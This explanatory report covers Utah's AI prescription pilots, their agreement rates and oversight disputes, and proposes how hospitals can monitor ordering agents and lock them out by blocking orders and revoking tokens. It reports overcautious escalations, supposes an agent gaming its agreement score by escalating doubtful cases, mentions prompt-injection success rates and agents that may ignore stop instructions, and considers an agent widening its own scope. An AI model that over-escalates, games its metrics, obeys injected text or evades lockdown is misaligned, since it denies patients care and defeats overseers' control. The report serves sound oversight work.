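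For August AI, the FAQ describes the same first phase as for the other renewal services but gives no thresholds. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment.

### Doctronic's first results

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the pilot launched. By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that could be exploited through deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

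In May the state released figures for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a blood result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

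Applied to all requests, these percentages come out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 66% |
| Renew | First reviewer wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal | 4% |
| Renew | Neither reviewer accepted the renewal | 2% |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19% |
| Escalate | Escalation was overcautious | 9% |

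The AI was too cautious more often than it was too willing to renew, which is the safer error. But without review, about one request in 50 would have led to a renewal that neither doctor was ready to accept. Many of those renewals may have been harmless, since the first doctor had asked for more information and may not have thought the drug was wrong.

The 97% figure makes the AI look somewhat better than it should, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The extra review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. If two doctors each independently accepted 91% of renewals, at least one would accept about 99%, but both would accept about 83%. Nolla's pilot requires two approvals for each prescription, so its reviewers could hold back a case that Doctronic's 97% would include as an agreement.

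Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't ask, both the AI and the doctor might approve the renewal without knowing about it. The state has started an independent review, which could help with the company's conflict of interest. It will help with missing information only if the reviewers can check the patient's medical record or contact the patient.

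These results are also well below the 99.2% agreement that Doctronic cites for its system. That figure is how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The study didn't test renewals, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. The pilot's 91% is much more relevant to whether the AI should renew drugs on its own, although neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports how many cases it is based on.

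Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can now "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state says it is in no rush for that to happen. Each adjustment would make the first results a weaker guide, because they came from a more cautious version of the system.

### Can an agent agree with doctors 98% of the time?

In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials wrote that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but gave no figure. If the claim is right, it is good news for Doctronic, because a doctor would object to the AI's decisions about as often as to a colleague's. But it also suggests that a 98% threshold may be higher than any agent can honestly reach.

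Suppose each request has one right answer, either to renew or not, and each doctor finds it with probability q, independently of other doctors. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with the AI 91% of the time. If doctors agree with each other at the same rate, then q, the probability that a doctor is right, is about 0.953. An AI that was always right would then agree with a doctor about 95% of the time, so it would usually fail a 98% test because of the doctors' errors. For a perfect AI to average 98%, doctors would have to be right 98% of the time, and they would then agree with each other in about 96% of cases.

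Legion's reviewers may well agree with each other more often than Doctronic's, since they see stable patients on a short list of drugs. If the test counts only the renewals Legion's agent recommends, the agent could also raise its score by escalating every doubtful request, which would be safe but make patients wait longer. Automation bias is a more worrying possibility, because doctors who defer to the agent would raise its score without making anyone safer, and a score of 99% could therefore reflect their inattention rather than the agent's quality.

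Whether a company meets a threshold also depends on how it counts. Doctronic's 91% would fail both Legion's 98% threshold and Nolla's 95%, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. A threshold therefore means little unless the agreement also defines who reviews each case and what counts as a disagreement.

Even a fair count would not show how dangerous the disagreements are, but the state has some evidence on this. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed. None of the cases it had reported by the time of the three-month update rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more informative than the agreement rate alone, but they include an error only if the reviewer notices it.

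### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could keep refilling an outdated treatment for years.

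The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the office and the Division replied that the pilot was still in phase one, so a physician was reviewing every refill before it went out. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and added safeguards. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting.

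The state had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension because a doctor was reading every renewal. Stopping the pilot would have protected patients only from errors that the reviewers missed, and it would have forced some patients to find their drugs elsewhere. But review in phase one doesn't resolve the board's main objection, which applies most strongly to phases two and three, when the drug goes out before any doctor has reassessed the patient. The directors wrote that the AI would have to show consistent safety before the pilot moved to the next phase, and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The signed agreement had no numerical benchmarks, so the board was being asked to trust the office's judgement.

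Doctronic said it was taking part in the process "as designed" and that physicians oversaw every prescription in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*.

The dispute seems to have changed how the state works with the board. They set up a joint working group, and the office now brings new clinical proposals to the group before approving them. In its slides, the state also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

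### Tighter terms for Doctronic

In a May memorandum, two weeks after the board's letter, the office addressed the complaint that Doctronic's AI can't access a patient's full medical record. The office considered allowing renewals only for patients who gave access to their record or accepted a free video visit. It instead required Doctronic to recommend one of these by the patient's second visit and write down the reason if the patient declines.

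The office argued for the milder rule mainly because it would preserve access. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office also argued that the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. This is less convincing, because metformin and several statins are on the formulary, and the same memorandum lists kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of what a record adds. The office also pointed out that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but they will no longer review every renewal in phase two.

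The memorandum also proposed safeguards for some of the riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and would refer the case to a physician if an answer was worrying. Current blood results would have to be on file. The patient would get 30 days' supply at first, see a physician at about day 90, and have a physician's review twice a year after that. These sensible conditions would add the test requirements missing from the formulary, which gives only each drug's name, uses and class. The office's later summary of contract changes mentions the removal of flecainide and butalbital but not these safeguards, so it isn't clear whether they are binding.

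The office wanted Doctronic to delete the statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" from its terms of service. It also wanted to remove the limit on damages for claims about renewals, which was the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

### What critics and defenders say

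In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies refills, and it urged the board to oppose unreviewed renewals until that evidence exists. This is the strongest criticism of the pilots because it concerns what the phase-one figures leave out, and it would still apply if agreement rose to 99%.

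The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staging itself because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes phase three, but it also describes how hospitals supervise doctors once they finish training. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts the comparison with doctors, but *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach flawed. TechTarget quotes Bressman's argument for a licensing system with common standards for when an AI is ready to practise. In Utah, each company has so far had its own thresholds.

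Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. This concern applies to Doctronic, whose other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe. The state has some control over such changes because the agreement limits Doctronic to the drugs on the formulary and requires written approval for changes to its proposal.

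Defenders argue that the present system also harms people. The office cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. An AI that renews prescriptions could help with only part of that, since it can't make a drug affordable or persuade someone to take it. Still, a patient whose blood pressure tablets run out on a Friday night may benefit a great deal from a renewal within minutes. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

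Oskowitz has gone further and called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nothing in the published data supports that. The pilot has no comparison group of patients who renewed through an ordinary clinic, so it can't yet show whether the AI is safer or more dangerous than a doctor.

### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare. It is unclear whether Doctronic or any other company has since reached phase two. The office's FAQ, which already covers Nolla's approval in October, explains how a company reaches that phase but doesn't name one that has. Nolla is unlikely to have done so by early December, because it first needs hundreds of cases, each read by two physicians.

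It is also unclear whether Doctronic still has permission to operate. Its 12-month waiver was due to end around 24 October 2026, and it had to request an extension at least 30 days before that. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ says the office may grant two, neither of them automatic. If the office didn't grant one, the waiver has lapsed and Doctronic's AI can no longer authorise renewals in Utah, even if a physician reads each one first.

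## What counts as a significant deviation

Utah's rules cover how an agent earns lighter review in more detail than how it loses that status. A company that misses a benchmark stops advancing, but it doesn't automatically go back a stage. For pilots that start new treatment, such as Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy names three events that immediately pause unreviewed prescribing: a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event. The company must report any of these within 24 hours. The office doesn't explain what makes a system failure "critical".

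Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has no automatic trigger. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. In a newer checklist for applicants, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office tells companies to propose their own protocol for returning to an earlier phase if performance worsens or patients are harmed.

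A significant deviation is a departure from an agent's authorised scope, required process or expected performance that is serious enough to justify cutting off its access. This definition is a proposal, not a rule in force. It leaves out many things that go wrong in ordinary care.

### Errors, near misses, adverse events, disagreement and drift

*About Medication Errors*, from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), gives the usual American definition of a medication error, which is any preventable event that may lead to inappropriate medication use or patient harm. This covers both a fatal overdose and a confusing label that nobody has misread yet, so any agent that places a thousand orders a day will make errors in this sense.

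"Near miss" has at least two meanings. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on a federal patient safety website, uses the term for any error that happens to cause no injury. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* limits it to events that never reach the patient. If a patient injects twice the right dose of enoxaparin and is unharmed, that is a near miss under the first definition but not the second. A contract that requires a company to report near misses should therefore define the term.

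An adverse event is harm from medical care, and it can happen without any error. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) estimates that about half of the harm from drugs is preventable. Some of the rest is "ameliorable", meaning that better care would have made it less severe. In the paper's example, a heart failure patient leaves hospital on furosemide, a drug that removes fluid, with no blood test planned. Ten days later, the patient has kidney injury and dangerously low potassium. Furosemide can cause both even when correctly prescribed, but a blood test within a week would have limited the harm. If an agent ordered the drug but omitted the test, that omission would be partly responsible for the severity of the harm.

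When a clinician disagrees with an agent, the clinician may be the one who is wrong, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies to publish their disagreement rate next to a measured rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other. High agreement can also hide the worst errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two automated judges, which are models that grade another AI system's output. Each judge reads 100 notes, five of which clinicians consider unsafe. The first passes every note, while the second flags all five unsafe notes and five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, even though the first misses every unsafe note and the second catches them all.

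Drift is a gradual change in performance with no single event to mark it. It can happen even when the agent stays the same, because its patients, the guidelines or the layout of the record change. Drift becomes a significant deviation when it crosses a limit the hospital set in advance.

### Scope, process and performance

| Kind of deviation | Example | What should trigger a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
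| Breach of scope | The agent orders a drug that is not on its permitted list | One event |
| Breach of process | A renewal reaches the pharmacy without the physician review it needed | One event, if the missing step protects patients |
| Fall in performance | The agent stays within its rules but chooses wrong doses more often than before | A rate above a set limit, or one severe error with a cause that will recur |

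Scope is the easiest to check. If Doctronic's AI renewed warfarin, which is not on its formulary, it would breach its scope even if the patient needed the drug and the dose was right.

Process covers the safeguards around an order, such as identity checks, hard stops and pre-issue review. A breach of process should count as significant if it makes the agent's next order more dangerous. If a hard stop for pregnancy fails to run, for example, the next order could injure a fetus. A company that files its monthly report late has also breached its agreement, but that breach should not count because the delay doesn't make the next order more dangerous.

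A hospital can tell whether an agent has become worse only if it has a baseline measurement of the agent's errors, ideally taken while clinicians were still reading every order.

### Grading an error by its severity

The most widely used severity scale for medication errors is the index from NCC MERP (2022), which has nine categories. The table applies it to the case in which an agent read an old kidney result and ordered twice the right daily dose of enoxaparin for the 82-year-old woman.

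| Category | Meaning | What happens to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Nothing yet, but the laboratory tool lists the oldest results first |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | A pharmacist stops the order |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm | She gets one extra dose and is fine |
| D | Staff had to monitor her to confirm there was no harm, or act to prevent it | Doctors repeat her blood tests for two days |
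| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | Her gut bleeds and she needs treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that caused or lengthened a hospital stay | The bleed keeps her in hospital for another week |
| G | Permanent harm | A bleed in the brain leaves her unable to speak |
| H | Staff had to intervene to keep her alive | She needs a ventilator |
| I | Death | She dies of the bleed |

Categories E, F, G and I require only that the error may have contributed to the harm. The index also counts an omission as reaching the patient, so an agent's failure to order a drug can't go into category B.

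The index grades outcomes, so it is a poor trigger by itself. The same enoxaparin order could fall anywhere from category B to category I, depending on the pharmacist, the patient and luck. If only harm counted, an agent would look safe for as long as pharmacists caught its errors.

A hospital could therefore grade each error twice, first by the category it reached and then by the worst category it could plausibly have reached if nobody had stepped in. An error would count as severe if the second grade was F or higher. Wu and colleagues graded potential harm in a similar way when they tested written AI advice. The grades would still involve judgement. Even trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred, according to AHRQ PSNet, so two people should grade each serious case independently.

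### When one event is enough

A hard stop can check a drug against a formulary without clinical judgement. The check should run outside the language model because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out, models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. If the check works, there should be almost no off-list orders, so even one is strong evidence that something is broken.

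Suppose an agent with a working check places an off-list order once in ten million orders, and an agent with a broken check does so once in a thousand. A broken check then makes an off-list order 10,000 times more likely. Even if only one agent in 1,000 has a broken check, after a single off-list order the odds are about ten to one that the agent's check is broken.

Clinical errors are different, because a good agent also makes some. Suppose a good agent makes one severe error in 10,000 orders and a deteriorated agent makes two. A single severe error then only doubles the odds that the agent has deteriorated. If the chance was one in 1,000 before the error, it is about two in 1,000 afterwards.

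A rule that locked out an agent after any severe error would soon lock out every busy agent. At 1,000 orders a day, an agent places 30,000 orders in 30 days. If one order in 10,000 contains a severe error, the chance of at least one in that time is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, the rule would cut the agent off every ten days. The PRACtICe study found severe errors in about 1 in 550 prescriptions by English general practitioners. At that rate, human prescribers would make about 55 severe errors in the same 30,000 prescriptions, so the lockdown would move patients from a safer prescriber to a more dangerous one. However, the agent's rate in this example is invented, and nobody has yet measured how often an agent that orders without review makes severe errors.

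A severe error should prompt an investigation the same day, because its cause may affect other patients. An agent that misread one ambiguous letter may never repeat the error, but an agent that can't read results from one laboratory will, and in that case a single error is enough to justify a lockdown. Engineers can often tell whether an error will recur by replaying the case several times in a copy of the record system, then running similar cases there.

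Abou Mrad and colleagues propose comparable triggers for automated judges: a statistical limit, the return of a known failure, or a report of serious harm. Each would lead to a review of the system rather than immediate removal. The return of a known failure is probably also good grounds for locking out an ordering agent, since it means an earlier repair didn't last.

### Watching the error rate

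A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart monitors an error rate by updating a running score after every audited order. Counting errors each month and comparing the total with a limit can leave a bad week unnoticed until the end of the month, or dilute it with three good ones. Factories used CUSUM charts first, and hospitals now use them to follow the results of surgery.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the standard formula for outcomes that either happen or don't. The user picks an acceptable error rate, θ₀, and a worse rate that the chart should detect, θ₁. After each order:

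new score = max(0, old score + w)

where w = ln(θ₁ ÷ θ₀) if the order contained an error, and w = ln[(1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀)] if it didn't. Each w is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the worse rate than at the acceptable one. The score therefore adds up weak evidence of the kind that a single clinical error provides. It can't fall below zero, so a long run of good orders doesn't build up credit that would hide a later decline.

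Suppose reviewers normally find an error of some kind in 5% of an agent's orders, and the hospital wants to know if that doubles to 10%. An error adds ln 2, or 0.69, and a correct order subtracts 0.054. Only the ratio matters, so the hospital can use round numbers: 13 points up for an error, one point down for a correct order. With an alarm at 30 points, a bad run might look like this:

| Audited orders | What the reviewer finds | Change | Score |
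|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | All correct | None, since the score is already zero | 0 |
| 8 | Error | +13 | 13 |
| 9–13 | All correct | −5 | 8 |
| 14 | Error | +13 | 21 |
| 15–18 | All correct | −4 | 17 |
| 19 | Error | +13 | 30: alarm |

Three errors in 19 orders set off the alarm. If they had been spread over 60 orders, the score would have dropped back to zero between them.

Three errors in 19 orders can also happen by chance. The table below gives the average time to an alarm for three limits, assuming the score starts at zero and reviewers audit 100 orders a day.

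| Alarm limit | False alarm, if the error rate is still 5% | True alarm, if the rate has doubled to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | After about 206 orders, or two days | After about 49 orders, or half a day |
| 45 | After about 600 orders, or six days | After about 82 orders, or less than a day |
| 100 | After about 13,700 orders, or four and a half months | After about 217 orders, or two days |

A limit of 30 is too low to use for lockdowns, since it would cut off a sound agent every other day. A limit of 100 is much more practical, but it takes longer to catch an agent whose error rate has risen. If the hospital audits a tenth of the agent's orders, the agent places about 2,200 orders during the average delay, and about 110 of them contain errors it would not have made at its old rate. A hospital could use a lower limit to start an investigation and a higher one to cut off access.

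*KAISEN* (2026) found a similar trade-off with models that predict patients' risk of disease. The test used 48 runs, each with a shift planted in the data. Doubling the alarm limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also roughly doubled the average delay and reduced detections from 41 to 38 of the 48 shifts.

The chart assumes that the agent's patients stay much the same. If a clinic starts sending it older patients who take many drugs, errors may rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, tried more than 100,000 scenarios with heart surgery data and found that a changing mix of patients considerably affects these charts. The usual remedy is to give each patient their own expected rate. This works well for surgery, where some patients are bound to do worse, but it could hide a fault in an agent. If the agent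 has always made mistakes with kidney patients, their expected error rate will be high and the chart won't flag the mistakes.

NCC MERP's *Statement on Medication Error Rates* holds that no rate of medication errors is acceptable and that rates are of no value for comparing organisations or tracking change. Its argument concerns errors that staff report voluntarily. A hospital that encourages reporting will record more errors than one that punishes it, so a rising count can be a good sign. A random audit of an agent's orders largely avoids this problem because the record system logs every order and the reviewers choose the sample. The objection still applies if the hospital changes its reviewers or its definition of an error partway through, since the measured rate would then change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

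None of these limits has an agreed number. Syed and colleagues, for example, propose that an agent's incident rate stay below a "defined threshold" but leave the organisation to define it. They describe their framework as untested.

### What sampling misses

A CUSUM chart works for common errors. Severe ones are too rare. If an agent makes three severe errors in a month and reviewers read a random 10% of its orders, the chance that they see any of the three is:

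1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If reviewers read 5% of orders, the low end of the range for long-term review in Doctronic's agreement, they have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the three. For a 90% chance, they would need to read about 54% of all orders.

Reviewers can do better by reading a larger share of the orders for high-risk drugs. For example, a hospital might check every anticoagulant order and 5% of the rest. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping a random sample of unflagged cases alongside any high-risk sample, and analysing the two separately. Without the random sample, nobody would review cases the hospital wrongly assumed were safe.

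Waiting for patient outcomes is no substitute. *CGR-CUSUM* compared ways to spot hospitals where implants fail too often. A chart that waited to learn whether each implant failed within a year was about a year behind charts that recorded failures as they occurred. Syed and colleagues argue that the time allowed to stop an agent should depend on the fastest believable route to harm. For insulin that means hours, so a hospital also needs signals that arrive long before the monthly audit:

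| Signal | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist queries | Wrong doses, duplicates and interactions, often before the first dose | A busy pharmacist may query less |
| Hard-stop logs | Attempts to leave the authorised scope, or a rule that has stopped working | A rewritten rule can multiply the count overnight |
| Cancelled orders | Orders that clinicians undo within minutes or hours | Plans also change for good reasons |
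| Abnormal laboratory results | High potassium, low blood sugar or a falling blood count after an agent's order | The patient's illness can cause the same result |
| Orders for antidotes | Overdoses of drugs such as opioids | The harm has already begun |

NCC MERP also recommends checking data from infusion pumps, bedside barcode scanners and overridden alerts. A hospital can compare each of these signals with its usual level and look into sudden changes, though none of them proves an error.

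A sudden drop in blocked requests can matter as much as a sudden rise. Suppose a rule about pregnancy normally blocks five requests a week and then blocks none for two weeks. If the requests arrive independently, this would happen by chance in only about one in 22,000 two-week periods. It is much more likely that the rule has stopped running, which would be a breach of process even if no pregnant patient had yet received a dangerous drug.

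Companies in Utah's care pathway pilots already track hard stops, escalations and complaints, and send these figures to the state monthly or quarterly. That is frequent enough to supervise a company, but someone closer to the agent would have to check the same logs every day to stop it in time.

### Hard cases

Suppose Nolla's agent, which may prescribe only acne treatments applied to the skin, orders doxycycline tablets for a patient whose dermatologist would have chosen the same drug. The patient benefits, but this is still a significant deviation because the check that should have blocked the tablets failed. The next patient might get isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects and that Utah explicitly bars the agent from ordering. A lockdown would take away a service that had just helped someone. But if the permitted list is too narrow, the people who set it can widen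 it, and the list would not limit the agent if the agent could widen it whenever it judged that best.

If a pharmacist stops an agent's order for ten times the right dose of insulin, the index puts the error in category B, the same as a trivial mistake caught in time, but its potential grade is I. The pharmacist catching the error doesn't count in the agent's favour. If the hospital had a dose limit that should have blocked the order, the limit's failure is a breach of process and justifies an immediate lockdown. If it had no such limit, the order is a single severe error, and the decision to lock the agent out depends on whether investigators find a cause that will recur. They have less time to decide than with a slower-acting drug, because another overdose could kill within hours.

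If a patient with no known allergies has a severe allergic reaction to a correctly chosen antibiotic, the agent has not deviated. Utah's rule for the care pathway pilots would still stop unreviewed prescribing, because it applies to any severe adverse event. That is reasonable for acne creams, which rarely cause severe harm, and it gives investigators time to check whether the order was faultless. The same rule would not work for anticoagulants. In ARISTOTLE, a large trial of apixaban published in 2011, about 2% of patients on the drug had a major bleed each year. If an agent renewed apixaban flawlessly for 5,000 such patients, about 100 major bleeds would be expected each year, and the rule would stop the agent about twice a week. For these drugs, the trigger should be more bleeding than expected, or evidence that an order contributed to a bleed.

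Clinicians also give agents faulty instructions. If a doctor tells an agent to renew warfarin and warfarin is outside its scope, the agent should refuse. If the order goes through, it is a breach of scope no matter who asked for it, because the limit exists partly to block bad requests. If the request is within scope, whether the agent has deviated depends on the information available to it. Suppose the agent orders a dose for the 80 kg patient whose weight someone entered as 176. If the record contains no other weight, the mistake belongs to the person who typed it, and the agent has not deviated. If the record shows 80 kg from the week before, a competent agent should have questioned the new figure, and the order counts as an error in the agent's performance. The hospital should record the case either way, since the person who typed the number may repeat the mistake.

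## What an access lockdown does

When a hospital finds a significant deviation, an access lockdown immediately removes the agent's power to place orders. The lockdown stays in force until the agent meets set conditions. It doesn't undo orders the agent has already placed, so the hospital then has to deal with those separately, including any wrong drugs that patients have already collected.

### Lockdown and its neighbours

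Several other measures also limit an agent, and "pause" could mean almost any of them.

| Measure | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Access lockdown | The agent can't place orders, though it may still read records | The next order could be dangerous |
| Return to full review | The agent drafts orders and a clinician signs each one | Reviewers can see the fault in a draft |
| Narrower scope | The agent loses some drugs, tests or patients | The fault clearly affects only those |
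| Slower rate | The agent places fewer orders an hour | Reviewers are falling behind |
| Complete shutdown | The agent stops running and can't read records either | Its summaries are wrong, or someone has stolen its credential |
| Product recall | The manufacturer corrects or removes the product for all its customers | The product itself is faulty |

Utah narrowed Doctronic's scope by removing flecainide and butalbital from the formulary, and the AI kept handling the other drugs. Slowing the rate at which an agent places orders gives reviewers time to catch up but doesn't make any single order safer. A recall can take weeks, so a hospital that has seen a dangerous order shouldn't wait for one.

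A hospital can combine a lockdown with a return to full review by removing the agent's power to sign orders but letting it keep drafting them. This works only if reviewers can see the fault. If the agent relies on an old creatinine result, that result would appear in both the draft and the agent's summary, and reviewers could miss the problem, so the agent should stop drafting too.

### Utah's 24-hour rule

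Utah's rule for its care pathway pilots comes close to a lockdown. When a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event pauses unreviewed prescribing, physicians go back to reviewing every case, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The rule covers Nolla's pilot and one from Expect Fitness, whose software plans pelvic-floor exercises.

It isn't clear whether the pause starts with the event or with the report that the company must send the state within 24 hours. If it starts with the report, an agent could keep sending prescriptions for up to a day after the company learns of a severe injury. The company may also take much longer than a day to learn of the injury.

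Full physician review is also an odd remedy for a data breach, because it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen credential to read records. While Nolla is in its first stage, the pause doesn't affect its prescriptions, since two physicians already read each one.

Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* describes the reporting duty as covering "adverse events", without the word "severe". Tretinoin often irritates the skin, so if every report starts a pause, this broader duty would leave Nolla's agent almost no time to work without review, and so the office's narrower wording is more practical.

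The office doesn't explain how a pause ends, and the agreements don't fill the gap:

- The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed agreement with Doctronic has no pause clause, though it becomes void if the company can't offer an adequate plan to fix a breach.
- The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the Legion agreement gives the agreement rates for moving forward but nothing about stopping and restarting.
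- Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's account of the newer agreements, explains how Nolla earns lighter review but not how it would regain it.

Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office can immediately remove a company that breaks its agreement, but the act has no steps for letting the company back in either.

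Published material doesn't settle whether a paused agent must return to stage one and qualify again on a new set of cases, or whether the office could restore unreviewed prescribing as soon as it was satisfied with the company's explanation. Requiring the agent to qualify again would be safer. Cybernews, citing the Los Angeles Times, puts Nolla's first stage at 100 patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also offers companies "cure periods", for example 30 days, to fix a breach before they face a penalty. This is reasonable for a late report. But a cure period should delay only the penalty, because 30 more days of dangerous orders could hurt a lot of people.

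### Blocking the next order

An agent's software can keep running after its legal permission ends. The Utah office can end Doctronic's agreement by email, and the company loses its protection when it receives the notice, but the AI can keep sending prescription renewals until someone turns it off.

There is no settled standard for locking down an ordering agent, so the sequence here is a proposal based on how record systems control access.

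A lockdown first sets the record system to reject any new signed order from the agent's identity. This is necessary because a language model may not follow an instruction to stop. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 attacks that hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email. About one in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, an older model. Current models may resist such attacks better, but the block works regardless of what the model does.

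The next step is to take back the agent's credentials. Most modern record systems use OAuth 2.0, a general standard that lets one program use another without knowing anyone's password. SMART on FHIR applies it to patient records. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent's software proves its identity to an authorisation server, a program that decides who gets access.
2. The server issues an access token, which lists what the agent may do and when the token expires.
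3. The agent sends the token with every request, and the record system checks it.
4. When the token expires, the software gets another. It may use a longer-lasting "refresh token", or it may prove its identity again with a secret key.

If a hospital cancels only the access token, the agent's software can get a new one within seconds. Staff must also cancel the refresh token and disable the agent's registration so that its secret key no longer works.

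Even then, the old access token may keep working. Many tokens carry a digital signature that the record system can verify without checking with the authorisation server whether the token has been cancelled. Such a token remains valid until it expires. A hospital can prevent this by having the record system check with the server on every request, or limit it by issuing tokens that expire quickly. SMART on FHIR recommends five minutes for software that runs in the background, but an hour is common for other apps.

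The cost of a delay is simple to calculate:

orders that get through = orders per hour × hours of delay

An agent that places 120 orders an hour places one every 30 seconds.

| How staff cut the agent off | Delay | Orders that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The record system refuses its orders | A few seconds | 1 at most |
| They wait for a five-minute token to expire | 5 minutes | 10 |
| They wait for a one-hour token to expire | 1 hour | 120 |
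| They cancel the access token but forget the refresh token, and notice the next morning | 12 hours | 1,440 |
| They wait until the end of Utah's 24-hour reporting period | 24 hours | 2,880 |

Most of those orders may be correct, but nobody will know which until someone checks them. A federal certification rule from 2024 gives record systems up to an hour to cut off an app when a patient withdraws permission. An hour may be acceptable for privacy, but it is too long for an agent that orders insulin.

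SMART on FHIR separates permission to read from permission to create, so a hospital can stop an agent from creating drug orders and still let it look up records. But permission to create a drug order doesn't distinguish an unsigned draft from an active order. If the hospital wants the agent to keep drafting, it needs a rule in the record system that rejects any order from the agent that isn't an unsigned draft. Because an access token keeps the permissions it was issued with, reducing an agent's permissions may have no effect until the old token expires.

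### Helpers, shared accounts and queues

An agent may pass parts of its work to other agents, each with its own token. Doctronic's proposal to Utah describes its product as a "multi-agent AI system". If a hospital cuts off the main agent but not the helper that submits orders, the helper may finish the tasks it already has. Syed and colleagues list failures that spread from one agent to another, and confusion over which agent has authority, as particular risks of multi-agent systems. A hospital needs to list every credential in the system in advance, because it will not have time to do so during a lockdown.

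An agent that works through a doctor's own login is harder to lock out, because staff can't block it without also blocking the doctor, who may be the best person to take over. Similarly, every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under a physician's licence and National Provider Identifier (NPI), so a pharmacy network that blocked that number would also block prescriptions the physician wrote personally. The agent should have a separate technical identity, even if a doctor's name appears on the order.

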